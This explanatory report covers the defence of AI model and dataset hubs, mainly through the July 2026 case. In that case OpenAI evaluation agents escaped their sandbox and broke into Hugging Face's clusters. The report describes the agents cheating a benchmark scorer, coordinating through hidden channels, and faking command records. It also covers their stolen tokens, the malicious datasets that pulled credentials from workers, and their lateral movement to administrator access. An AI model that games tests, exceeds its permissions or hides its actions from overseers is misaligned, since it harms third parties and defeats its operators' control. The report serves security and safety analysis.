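# Protecting AI model and dataset hubs from automated agents

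## What model and dataset hubs hold and how they work

A model and dataset hub is an online platform where people publish, store and download trained AI models, the data for training and testing them, and small applications that demonstrate them. The best known is Hugging Face, which three founders started in 2016 and which the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026. Most of what a hub holds is free to download. A hub also accepts uploads from nearly anyone who registers, opens many of those files on its own machines, and issues the credentials that people and programs use to access them. These features make a hub an attractive target, and in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

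The platform is large and growing fast. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, gave figures for 2025 of 13 million users, more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 public datasets. By the autumn report the totals had passed 3 million models, with 1 million datasets and 1.5 million applications, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of it. The company's chief executive spoke of 18 million users in September, as Diario TI's *Hugging Face proyecta 100 millones de desarrolladores tras el acuerdo con Nvidia* relates. (The counts don't all agree. Nvidia's own announcement that month still gave 500,000 datasets, perhaps an old number carried over.)

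The rate at which new repositories arrive matters more for security than the totals do. Users added about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, or about 6,600 a day, far more than any staff could review by hand. 凤凰网 reports that in September about one new repository in seven came from client software that labels itself as an automated agent, meaning an AI model that chooses its own sequence of actions and carries them out using connected tools.

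### One dataset, from upload to download

Suppose a meteorologist wants to publish ten years of weather-station readings. She opens an account with a password, then creates an access token for her upload script. The token is a secret string that lets anyone who holds it act as her account, within set permissions. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, she can use it in place of a password with Git, the standard program for keeping versions of files, or pass it to the company's Python libraries.

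The hub checks the access token but cannot identify who sent it. If a user leaves a copy in a shared notebook, anyone who finds it can read the user's private files, and change them if the token allows writing, until the user revokes it. The damage may also reach the repositories of any organisation the user belongs to, because an ordinary token gives access to those as far as the user's role permits. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) records that in June 2026 the company gave enterprise customers service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people, and a way for automated builds to publish without storing a token.

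A user's files go into a repository, where each upload creates a new version and leaves the old ones in place. A colleague can therefore retrieve the files exactly as they stood in March, but a password uploaded by mistake also stays in the history after the user deletes it from the newest version. Git handles very large files poorly. The hub therefore keeps a small pointer file in the Git repository and the bulk of the data in remote storage, cut into blocks, as TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA vuole comprare Hugging Face* explains. The storage system keeps only one copy of identical blocks, so when the user corrects part of a file, only the changed blocks take up new space.

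The upload also triggers automatic scans. Hugging Face checks new files for known malware, secrets that users left in them by accident, and file formats that can carry code. It shows the results next to the files.

Then the hub processes what she sent to build a preview. Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* describes a service with a queue of jobs, workers that run them, and a cache that stores the results. One job lists the parts of the dataset. Another extracts the first 100 rows of each part. A third downloads the whole dataset, converts it to Parquet (a format that stores tables column by column, which makes them quick to search), and publishes the converted copy on the hub. When a visitor opens the page, the service loads the rows from the cache. It handles searches and requests for rows further down on demand, without a queued job.

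A processing worker is a machine or container on the hub's side that opens uploaded files. The worker that runs the conversion job reads every byte the uploader supplied and writes its output back to the hub, so the service must have some permission to write there. According to an older edition of Hugging Face's documentation (*Overview*), the conversion also covers private datasets that belong to paying accounts.

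Most workers of this kind run in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it its own view of the disk and of running processes, though it usually shares the core of the operating system with other containers on the same machine. That machine is called a node, and a cluster is a group of nodes that one piece of management software, very often Kubernetes, treats as a single pool, starting containers wherever there is room. This uses hardware efficiently, but it means that the program that opens a stranger's file runs on the same hardware as other programs. According to the security company Elastic, the worker that the July intruders reached ran in a production Kubernetes cluster.

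A sandbox is any environment that deliberately restricts what the program inside it can read, change or contact. A container can serve as one, but how well it works depends on which credentials, shared folders and routes to the rest of the network its operators leave accessible.

Finally, a student in another country wants the readings. His program specifies the repository, and the version if he wants a particular one, then fetches the pointer and the blocks and reassembles the file. A public dataset needs no token. The owner of a gated repository admits only people who have asked for access, so the program must present the token of someone with permission. Once the file has been downloaded, the hub no longer controls it, and it opens on the student's computer with whatever permissions his program has.

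### Why a hub opens files from strangers

A hub could simply store uploaded files and return them without opening them. A malicious dataset would then be a problem only for whoever downloaded it.

A hub without previews would be hard to use. Datasets can run to terabytes, as MotherDuck's *Boosting datasets discoverability for AI using DuckDB* (2024) points out, and previews let people look at the data before they download it. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, people can also search the text, run database queries in the browser and share links to single rows. Search engines index the previews, which helps people find the data. Removing previews would not fully solve the problem, because a malware scanner also has to read a file to judge it, and complicated file formats can cause errors in a scanner as well as in a preview program.

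*Dataset viewer on Hugging Face*, written by the engineer who built the viewer, reports that in 2021 the platform's datasets came in many different forms and that many were generated by Python scripts. Such a dataset has no rows to show until somebody runs its script. A service that promised a preview of every public dataset therefore had to either run code from strangers or leave many datasets without a preview.

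To be searchable and browsable, a hub has to process files it has no reason to trust. Its operators can still choose which formats it processes and what the processing machine can reach if something goes wrong.

### Models and Spaces

A model repository typically holds the weights (the numbers that training produced, often many gigabytes), configuration files, a descriptive page, and sometimes code needed to run the model. The hub can list a model after reading little more than the configuration and description. People who download the model face more risk than the hub does, because their programs load the weights and may run the code that comes with them. Some customers never download the model. They pay Hugging Face to run it on dedicated machines, or send their requests through the hub to outside computing companies, and those machines load the model instead.

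A Space is an application that a user runs on Hugging Face's machines. Its owner uploads the source code, the hub builds a container from it, and visitors use the result in a browser. Because the service exists to run strangers' code, its engineers can't mistake that code for harmless data, as they might with a table of weather readings, which looks like something a program will only read. Many Spaces also call outside services, and their owners store passwords and access keys for those services in the Space's settings, so the hub holds secrets that give access to other systems.

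### What an intruder would want

A hub's holdings vary considerably in value to an attacker, and some of the most valuable never appear on its website.

| What the hub holds | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | Alter files that other people will load and run |
| Private and gated repositories | Copy unreleased models, or data that the owner shares with few people |
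| Users' access tokens, and the secrets they keep in Spaces | Act as those users, on the hub and on outside services |
| The hub's cloud and cluster credentials | Reach storage and machines far from the point of entry |
| Signing keys, the secrets with which a service creates tokens | Make new tokens that the hub's systems accept as valid |
| The hub's source code | Study it for further weaknesses |

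Anyone can already download public files, so their value to an intruder lies in who runs them. In the spring report, Hugging Face found that the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, while roughly half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each. An intruder who could change files would need to alter only a few of the most popular ones to reach a great many machines. Some of those machines probably belong to large companies, since over 30% of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts on the platform.

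A hub's reputation is also valuable, and attackers can exploit it without breaking in. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes 3,501 Spaces that steered visitors towards password-stealing software. The attackers had just registered accounts and published pages.

The hub's trust boundaries determine how much of the table a single malicious upload puts at risk. A trust boundary is a place where data or a request passes from a party the system has no reason to trust to a part of the system that will act on it. The weather dataset crossed several. When it arrived, the hub could confirm that the token was valid and allowed writing, but this was no evidence that the contents were safe. When the processing worker opened it, a program running inside the hub read bytes that a stranger had chosen. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*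 (2026), the company's notice about the July intrusion, calls the data-processing pipeline the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed".

A boundary that users don't see separates the worker's container from everything else, including its node, the cluster's other nodes, the databases and the cloud account. Security engineers call it lateral movement when an intruder uses access to one system to reach others. If the worker can reach nothing important, a malicious dataset only breaks one preview, but if the worker can read a credential that works across the cluster, the same dataset may compromise most of what the table above lists. In July, the intruders collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters, though Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces.

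The last boundary is between the hub and the downloader. The student trusts that the file is the one the meteorologist published, and that she meant well. The hub can help him with the first assumption, but much less with the second.

### Other hubs and companies' internal stores

Other platforms combine the same parts in different proportions. ModelScope, run by the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most similar to Hugging Face. It hosts models, datasets and applications, so it has to guard much the same boundaries. Google's Kaggle developed around data-science competitions. Its users write and run notebooks (documents that mix text with live code) on Kaggle's own machines, so Kaggle routinely has to isolate strangers' code. The Ollama library distributes packaged models that people run on their own computers with the Ollama program. It has no collection of datasets to preview, which removes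 one large reason to process uploads centrally, but people who download a model still have to trust the file.

Many companies also keep an internal package store, a server that holds their private software and saves copies of public packages for employees' machines to use. JFrog's Artifactory is a widely used example. Most uploads come from colleagues, so the store receives fewer hostile files than a public hub does. But firms often cut sensitive machines off from the internet and leave the package store as the only outside service they can contact, so a flaw in the store may give those machines a route to the internet.

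The software developer Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that OpenAI's evaluation agents found a flaw of this sort in Artifactory. It was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's makers did not yet know about and so had no fix for. Keeping software up to date does not protect against a zero-day until a fix exists. In the meantime, a network has to rely on measures that limit what intruders can do once they are inside.

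## What automated agents change for a hub's defenders

Engineers built most of a hub's defences to stop human intruders. Automated agents exploit the same weaknesses, and their activity often looks similar in the logs. But the person behind an agent may be a criminal, a careless researcher or an honest user, and that affects which controls help. Agents can also repeat failed attempts more often and more cheaply than nearly any human intruder.

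### Who is behind the agent

Criminals or states operate some agents. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports a warning from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that attackers are using AI agents to speed up and expand attacks on federal agencies. Complaints won't stop operators who want the break-in to succeed, so the hub has to rely on its own controls. Their main constraint may be getting a good enough model. AI companies try to block hacking requests on their public services, but attackers can avoid those blocks by downloading an open-weight model and running it privately. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

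Other agents exceed the task that their operator gave them, as OpenAI's did in July. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent behaviour that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. AISI also had an incident, when agents in a routine cyber test acted against real people and organisations. Operators in these cases generally want to stop the agents once they know, so a hub gains a lot from working out quickly whose agents they are and whom to call. It cannot count on the operator noticing first. OpenAI connected its agents to the July intrusion only a week after the break-in ended.

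A legitimate user's agent may also cause harm because of something it reads. Suppose a student asks an agent to summarise a weather dataset, and the dataset's description contains hidden instructions to publish the student's private files. If the agent complies, the hub receives requests from a real user with a valid access token, so keeping intruders out doesn't help. It does help to limit what the token permits and which tools the agent can use.

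Finally, some agents use a hub as free storage or to relay their traffic. In May 2026, before the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents used access tokens they had found online to set up a Space that worked as a web proxy, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Uploading stolen data to a public repository may require only an ordinary account with ordinary permissions. In that case, access checks would not block the upload, so the hub has to look at what accounts do with their access.

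The same agents can fit several of these descriptions at once. The agents in the July intrusion exceeded their task, broke in much as criminals would, and used a public dataset as their command channel. From the first alert, a defender usually can't tell whether the operator is a thief or a laboratory, and has to contain the intrusion either way.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A human intruder who fails repeatedly will often move on to an easier target, but an agent can keep trying for as long as someone pays for the computing, and a thousand copies can work at once. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators of the July case, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on their tests, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

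A failed attack can cost the attacker almost nothing. In June 2026 the security company Sysdig watched someone develop an automated attack tool that made hundreds of model calls per attack. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that the developer sent those calls to someone else's Ollama server, which accepted requests from the internet without a password. The developer paid nothing for the computing, and researchers have counted roughly 175,000 similarly exposed servers. At that point the tool had attacked only private practice targets, and Clark leaves open whether its purpose was legitimate.

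Simple probability shows why this matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1-(1-p)^n

Here 1-p is the chance that a single attempt fails, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that they all do.

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 17,600 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | almost certain |
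| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 83% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 16% |

The last column uses 17,600 attempts, the number of automated actions that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found in the July intrusion, as The Decoder reports. At p = 0.1%, an attacker who gives up after 100 attempts gets in about 10% of the time. With 17,600 attempts, the chance that every one fails is about 1 in 44 million. Making each attempt ten times less likely to work still leaves an 83% chance of a break-in. To keep that chance under 1%, the hub would have to reduce p to below about 1 in 1.75 million.

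These numbers overstate the danger in one way, because not every action is a separate attempt. Many actions only list a folder or read a reply, and one serious attempt may take a long series of them, so the real number of attempts in July, n, was much smaller.

Real attempts are also not independent. Suppose only one hub in ten has a flaw the agents can find, and each attempt at such a hub works 1% of the time. Averaged over all hubs, a single attempt still succeeds 0.1% of the time, but 17,600 attempts get into only about 10% of hubs, because no number of attempts will work at the rest. Copies of one model probably also share blind spots, so a thousand copies would find fewer flaws than a thousand different attackers. Defenders therefore gain far more from removing a flaw entirely than from making it harder to exploit.

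Once one agent finds a working method and posts it where others can read it, the others' chance of success jumps from very low to nearly certain. A single agent can also learn from its own failures. In a campaign against code repositories in early 2026, a bot tried the same target six times over 18 hours. Its first four attempts failed because of a technical fault, and the last two worked after further changes. A formula that assumes the same chance of success for every attempt doesn't account for this learning. Defenders can change the odds too. If an alert leads them to close the route, every later attempt through it will fail.

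Layered defences add much less protection if an intruder that fails at one layer can wait there and retry. Suppose an intruder has to get past three independent controls, each of which lets through one attempt in a thousand. If it must beat all three in a single attempt, it needs a billion attempts on average. If it can get past one, keep its position and start on the next, it needs only 3,000. OpenAI recommends several independent controls because agents must then get past all of them "simultaneously", but this is true only if an intruder that fails at one layer loses the progress it made at earlier ones. Short-lived credentials and machines that are frequently rebuilt from scratch can have that effect.

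### What agents have managed so far

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides the strongest controlled evidence. It describes a test of two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated internal company network with separate Windows systems for the office, administration and research. AISI built the simulation with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The builders hardened the network and did not plant a way in. An agent began on a machine with network access but no login credentials, and was told only to obtain the stored password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research network's chief administrator.

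GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardened cyber range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range. These results suggest that success depended on the model and very little on luck, so they fit badly with treating runs as independent attempts that each have a small chance of success.

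The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. The testers had turned off one Windows defence for stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the agents make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach internal services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. The NCSC warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

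The unplanned starting position makes the test more relevant to a hub in one way, because an intruder who has taken over a processing worker is already inside. In July the worker also held usable credentials, which the agents in Zero Energy did not have. The rest of the setting is less relevant, because Zero Energy has Windows machines on a company's own premises, while Hugging Face runs containers in the cloud.

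Results on other targets are more uneven. In the tests described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, but none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at the three lower levels, and also none of the elite. Progress is fast, though. In April 2026, the best-performing model completed AISI's earlier, much weaker simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts.

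Real intrusions show what laboratory tests leave out, but it is less certain who or what carried them out. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) reconstructs one that Sysdig recorded on May 10, 2026. The intruder entered through a published flaw in marimo, a notebook program, for which a fix existed. The intruder then used credentials on that machine to access a cloud account, found a key to a gateway server there, and copied an internal database through that server. Clark puts the whole sequence at under an hour, but the published timestamps span about 69 minutes. Most of that was a pause before the intruder first used a stolen cloud credential, after which reaching and copying the database took less than six minutes.

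Clark infers from the commands that an AI agent was choosing them as it went. The commands included guesses at database table names, with no earlier check of which application the database belonged to. They separated their output with markers better suited to a program than to a human reader, and one batch opened with a planning note in Chinese, roughly "see what else we can do". A careful human-written script could show any one of these signs, so the argument depends on their appearing together within two minutes. The argument is good, but it covers only the part of the intrusion after the initial entry.

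Between February 21 and March 2, 2026, a bot called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, trying one target six times. GitHub lets a project run automated jobs whenever someone proposes a change, and some projects had set up these jobs so that a stranger's code or text could run with the project's permissions. A hub faces a similar risk when its workers open uploaded files.

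*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), a report for the security company StepSecurity, gives varying totals for the bot's successful attacks. In its accounts of the individual targets, the bot clearly ran its own code at three projects, probably did so at two more, and ran only part of its attack at a sixth. The worst hit was Trivy, a popular security scanner, where the attacker used a stolen token to hide the repository and delete years of releases. At the seventh project, the bot planted instructions for an AI code reviewer. The reviewer refused them twice, and its restricted tools would not have let it change files anyway.

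It is unclear how independently the bot acted. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5, but Upwind guesses in its *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* that a penetration tester (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) was behind it. According to SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise*, the bot also claimed to have scanned 47,391 repositories. If that is true, it found a handful of serious openings by searching far more repositories than a person would usually have the patience to check.

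### Is this an AI story?

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) argues that the July case came from ordinary failures of isolation and response. OpenAI gave each agent its own container but let all of them reach one internet-connected package store, where many logged in with the same credential, so agents could leave notes for one another without exploiting any flaw. In late June OpenAI's staff traced a suspicious scan to the agents and let the evaluation continue. Later, after a clean-up, another model found leftover key material in the store and used it to regain administrator access. Horatau concludes that nearly everything OpenAI presents as a capability is "a joint property of the model and an environment it ran in".

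OpenAI calls the same events "a critical shift in the security landscape". It argues that defenders can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or is limited by the attention of a few people. But OpenAI also concedes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and it recommends familiar measures such as minimal permissions and strong authentication.

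Much of the evidence outside the July case favours Horatau. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory for the Open Source Security Foundation, traces the hackerbot-claw attacks to common misconfigurations and lists existing controls against them. The marimo intruder needed an unpatched program and credentials left on disk. A SANS Institute survey of industrial networks, covered in Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), found that the entry points were largely the same as the year before, but attacks had become faster, more numerous and harder to notice.

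Horatau claims more in the title than the argument supports. If the environment mostly determined the outcome, changing the model should make little difference. Zero Energy comes close to testing this, and on the same network one model always failed while two newer ones always succeeded. Horatau wrote three months before those results. The July agents also found zero-days, so not everything they exploited was a lapse in routine maintenance.

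OpenAI's version is weakest where it describes the systems that fell as "hardened production environments". A single malicious dataset could extract production credentials from a Hugging Face worker. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, also ran code on one of those workers by reproducing another agent's earlier attack. So a model that could not break into a hardened network could still carry out at least part of the July intrusion after a stronger model had done it first. OpenAI also has an interest in using the word "shift", because a change in the world is easier to explain than a 
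badly isolated package store.

On balance, Horatau seems right about which controls a hub needs, and OpenAI seems right that there is little room for error in applying them. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by a container specialist, takes a similar position. The specialist was surprised at how well agents chain flaws together, but recommends the "same old tricks", applied more thoroughly.

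Attackers can act much faster than defenders respond. After hackerbot-claw attacked a project belonging to the software company Datadog, the project's maintainers deployed emergency fixes within nine hours, which Sharma considers fast. At Trivy, the attacker was using the stolen token 19 minutes after the job that exposed it.

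## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be taking a test of how well two OpenAI models could attack software. Hugging Face, the agents' operator and a team of outside researchers have each published an account. The accounts agree on the main events but disagree about what the agents were trying to achieve. Their descriptions of the damage also differ, but can be reconciled.

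### The test

The evaluation, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks, each based on a real vulnerability in widely used software. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, reports that academic researchers published it in May 2026, when the best model solved 157 of the tasks. An agent receives a known flaw and must use it to attack a target program and retrieve a flag, a secret string that only a successful attacker should be able to read. The instructions allow the agent to use only that flaw.

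Some of the tasks have no solution, because some flaws don't give an attacker enough control. The benchmark's developers did not intend this, but it is often hard to tell in advance which tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. The developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, are impossible. Both figures could be right if agents sometimes obtained a flag by a forbidden route, since OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained.

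OpenAI ran the July tests on two models and switched off their safeguards against hacking to measure their full ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and an internal research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model. OpenAI called it a "pre-release model" in July, but in its August report described it as a prototype that it never intended to release.

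The agents' containers had no direct route to the internet, so they fetched software packages through OpenAI's internal Artifactory store.

### From the package store to Hugging Face

In May, agents in training runs began to leave one another notes in the store, and on June 26 other agents took administrator control of it. Their traffic knocked it offline on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the flaw the agents had used to take control, and resumed the tests on July 7.

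The rebuilt store had another flaw, which let agents make it fetch outside web pages. OpenAI times the first successful connection at 12:06 a.m. on July 8 (all times are UTC). That afternoon an agent found that it could create folders in the store. By late evening it had concluded that its task was impossible, and it used a folder's name to ask other agents for help. Within six hours of that first message, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages through folder names.

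On July 9, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet without a password, and used it as a base for what followed. Modal's own platform was not compromised. The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' working access tokens in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents.

At 04:38 on July 11, a processing worker at Hugging Face opened a malicious dataset and returned some of its local files, including production credentials. The dataset exploited a flaw that let a data file direct the program reading it to other files on the same machine. Hundreds of agents stopped work on their other projects to join the intrusion. Just after 16:00, an agent ran its own commands on a worker through a second flaw, which let text in a dataset's configuration run as code.

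From there the agents exploited credentials accessible from the worker and accounts with more permissions than necessary. By midnight they had full control of a node, and early on July 12 they started their own containers in two connected clusters. According to OpenAI, the agents went from one worker to administrator-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. Some outside process probably killed them, but no one has identified it. The remaining agents went on to download private benchmark files and source code until Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. The last recorded action was at 14:14 that afternoon. It is hard to say how much further the attack would have gone if the coordinators had kept running.

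### The scale, and who could see what

Hugging Face sorted the roughly 17,600 actions it recovered into about 6,280 clusters of related actions, according to a summary reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). About 4,900 of the actions preceded the break-in itself, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. They took place on July 9 and 10, before the agent had obtained a secret from any Hugging Face worker, and include its escape from OpenAI's sandbox and the building of a command channel. The other 12,700 or so took place during the three days of the break-in, 7,677 of them on July 11. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions led nowhere.

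OpenAI counts machines and files instead. It found that agents ran code on 41 processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Three researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never found the board, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on it around the start of the attack joined.

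None of the three parties had a complete view of the intrusion. Hugging Face had its own platform logs and logs it retrieved from the hijacked application on Modal. It decoded most of the agents' encrypted material but could not see their reasoning. When it published its first notice on July 16, it did not know which model the agents ran on.

OpenAI had the transcripts, which show the models' step-by-step reasoning next to their actions, and the remains of the package store. It also had an obvious interest in how the incident was portrayed. The company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, which makes them somewhat more credible, though CrowdStrike was working on OpenAI's behalf.

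Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts with the reasoning intact. They were unpaid, except for free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of what agents did on the main message board between July 7 and 13. The terms of the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how far the intruders got inside Hugging Face, and how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the researchers say that, except where they note it, this removed nothing important to their conclusions.

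Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the researchers had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They caught the model making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. At least 96 transcripts also contained faked records of commands, because agents had worked out how to show one command while running another. All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious experiments.

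Two groups with no access to either company studied material the agents left in public. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* analyses files from two public repositories that the agents used for storage. HiddenLayer recovered 510 of 544 items, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, and they cover about eight and a half hours of an attack that lasted days. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reconstructs over 80,000 pieces of attack code from chains of public short links. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own findings, but had not known about that collection of links, which was still online two months later. Such material is good evidence of what agents tried, but confirming whether an attempt worked usually requires the companies' logs.

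### What the agents reached

The discrepancy in the number of machines is the easiest to settle. OpenAI reports full control of "at least one" node, while noze reports that the agents set up self-restarting programs on eleven. These figures are compatible because "at least one" is a minimum. Eleven nodes could also easily hold 41 workers, since a node runs many containers. Neither account establishes that the agents had full control of all eleven.

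The companies also differ on how much access the agents had to Hugging Face's clusters. According to OpenAI's summary, the agents had administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a container with sweeping permissions in another. Hugging Face found that one stolen credential carried administrator rights across several clusters. Hugging Face was in a better position to know what its own credential allowed, and elsewhere in its report OpenAI also describes administrative access "across multiple Hugging Face clusters".

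Outsiders can't check whether Hugging Face and OpenAI agree on which private data the agents accessed, because OpenAI doesn't name every dataset. Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to hold challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and from CyberGym, a similar benchmark that shares many of its tasks. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches. OpenAI lists individual thefts: a 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account, a 16 MB CyberGym archive, ten protected rows from a model-evaluation dataset, and a few rows from another private dataset. All of these could have come from the five datasets Hugging Face counted.

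One agent copied the rows taken from a private dataset into a public one, where other people could in principle have read them. The agents also put the 16 MB archive in a public dataset, but they encrypted it first.

Hugging Face's statement about customer content also does not cover the other material the agents accessed. They read an internal database, searched the company's Slack messages for information about their own evaluation, collected a large number of credentials, and copied source code. The database appears unchanged, and noze reports that network records rule out a bulk copy of it.

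OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts of the attempted change to the source code appear to conflict. According to OpenAI, on July 13 agents modified a private code repository and opened a draft pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the main code. That triggered an automated build on Hugging Face's system, which briefly ran the agents' code and sent a signal out over the network. OpenAI says the pull request was then closed and its branch (a separate working copy of the code) deleted, with nothing merged or released. Hugging Face's review confirmed that the agents had permission to write, but found no unauthorised changes or branches. That finding probably describes the repository after the branch was deleted.

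Hugging Face found no tampering with users' public models, datasets or Spaces, though the agents did create public datasets of their own to carry commands and stolen data. It also checked its published packages and container images, which matched their expected digests (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents). These findings are the most reassuring part of the record for anyone who downloads from the hub, but they come from Hugging Face's own review. METR and Redwood could not examine the extent of the break-in.

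Other companies and their customers suffered smaller losses. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that agents used exposed credentials to get into one account on each of four outside services. They routed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. OpenAI's losses were considerable. On July 19, almost a week after Hugging Face had shut the intruders out, agents in OpenAI's research systems broke out of a container and read 956 secrets from the company's credential store.

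### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face believes the agents came to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI similarly says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could calculate the correct one for any task. But the benchmark's published paper had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected, and many hoped that Hugging Face held code or records of earlier test runs that would show how it worked.

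The researchers had analysis agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
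| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The table's figures of 97 and 89 are too close to be conclusive. Each agent was also assigned one main motive, which was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records of attempts for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully. The sample also leaves out the agents that started the search. The first request for Hugging Face credentials came from an agent that wanted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym.

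The dispute is partly about wording, because the record of a successful attempt contains a solution and may also show how the scorer treated it. Still, the METR and Redwood account seems better because it explains why agents that could already calculate their flags kept going, which a search for answers does not. Hugging Face had to infer the motive from outside, and the benchmark files the agents took would have been useful for either purpose.

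A hub that holds no benchmark solutions may still become a target, because agents may act on a guess about what it holds. Many of the agents had no clear idea of how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. One of the leading agents hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be running the test's target programs, but the researchers could find no good reason for the idea.

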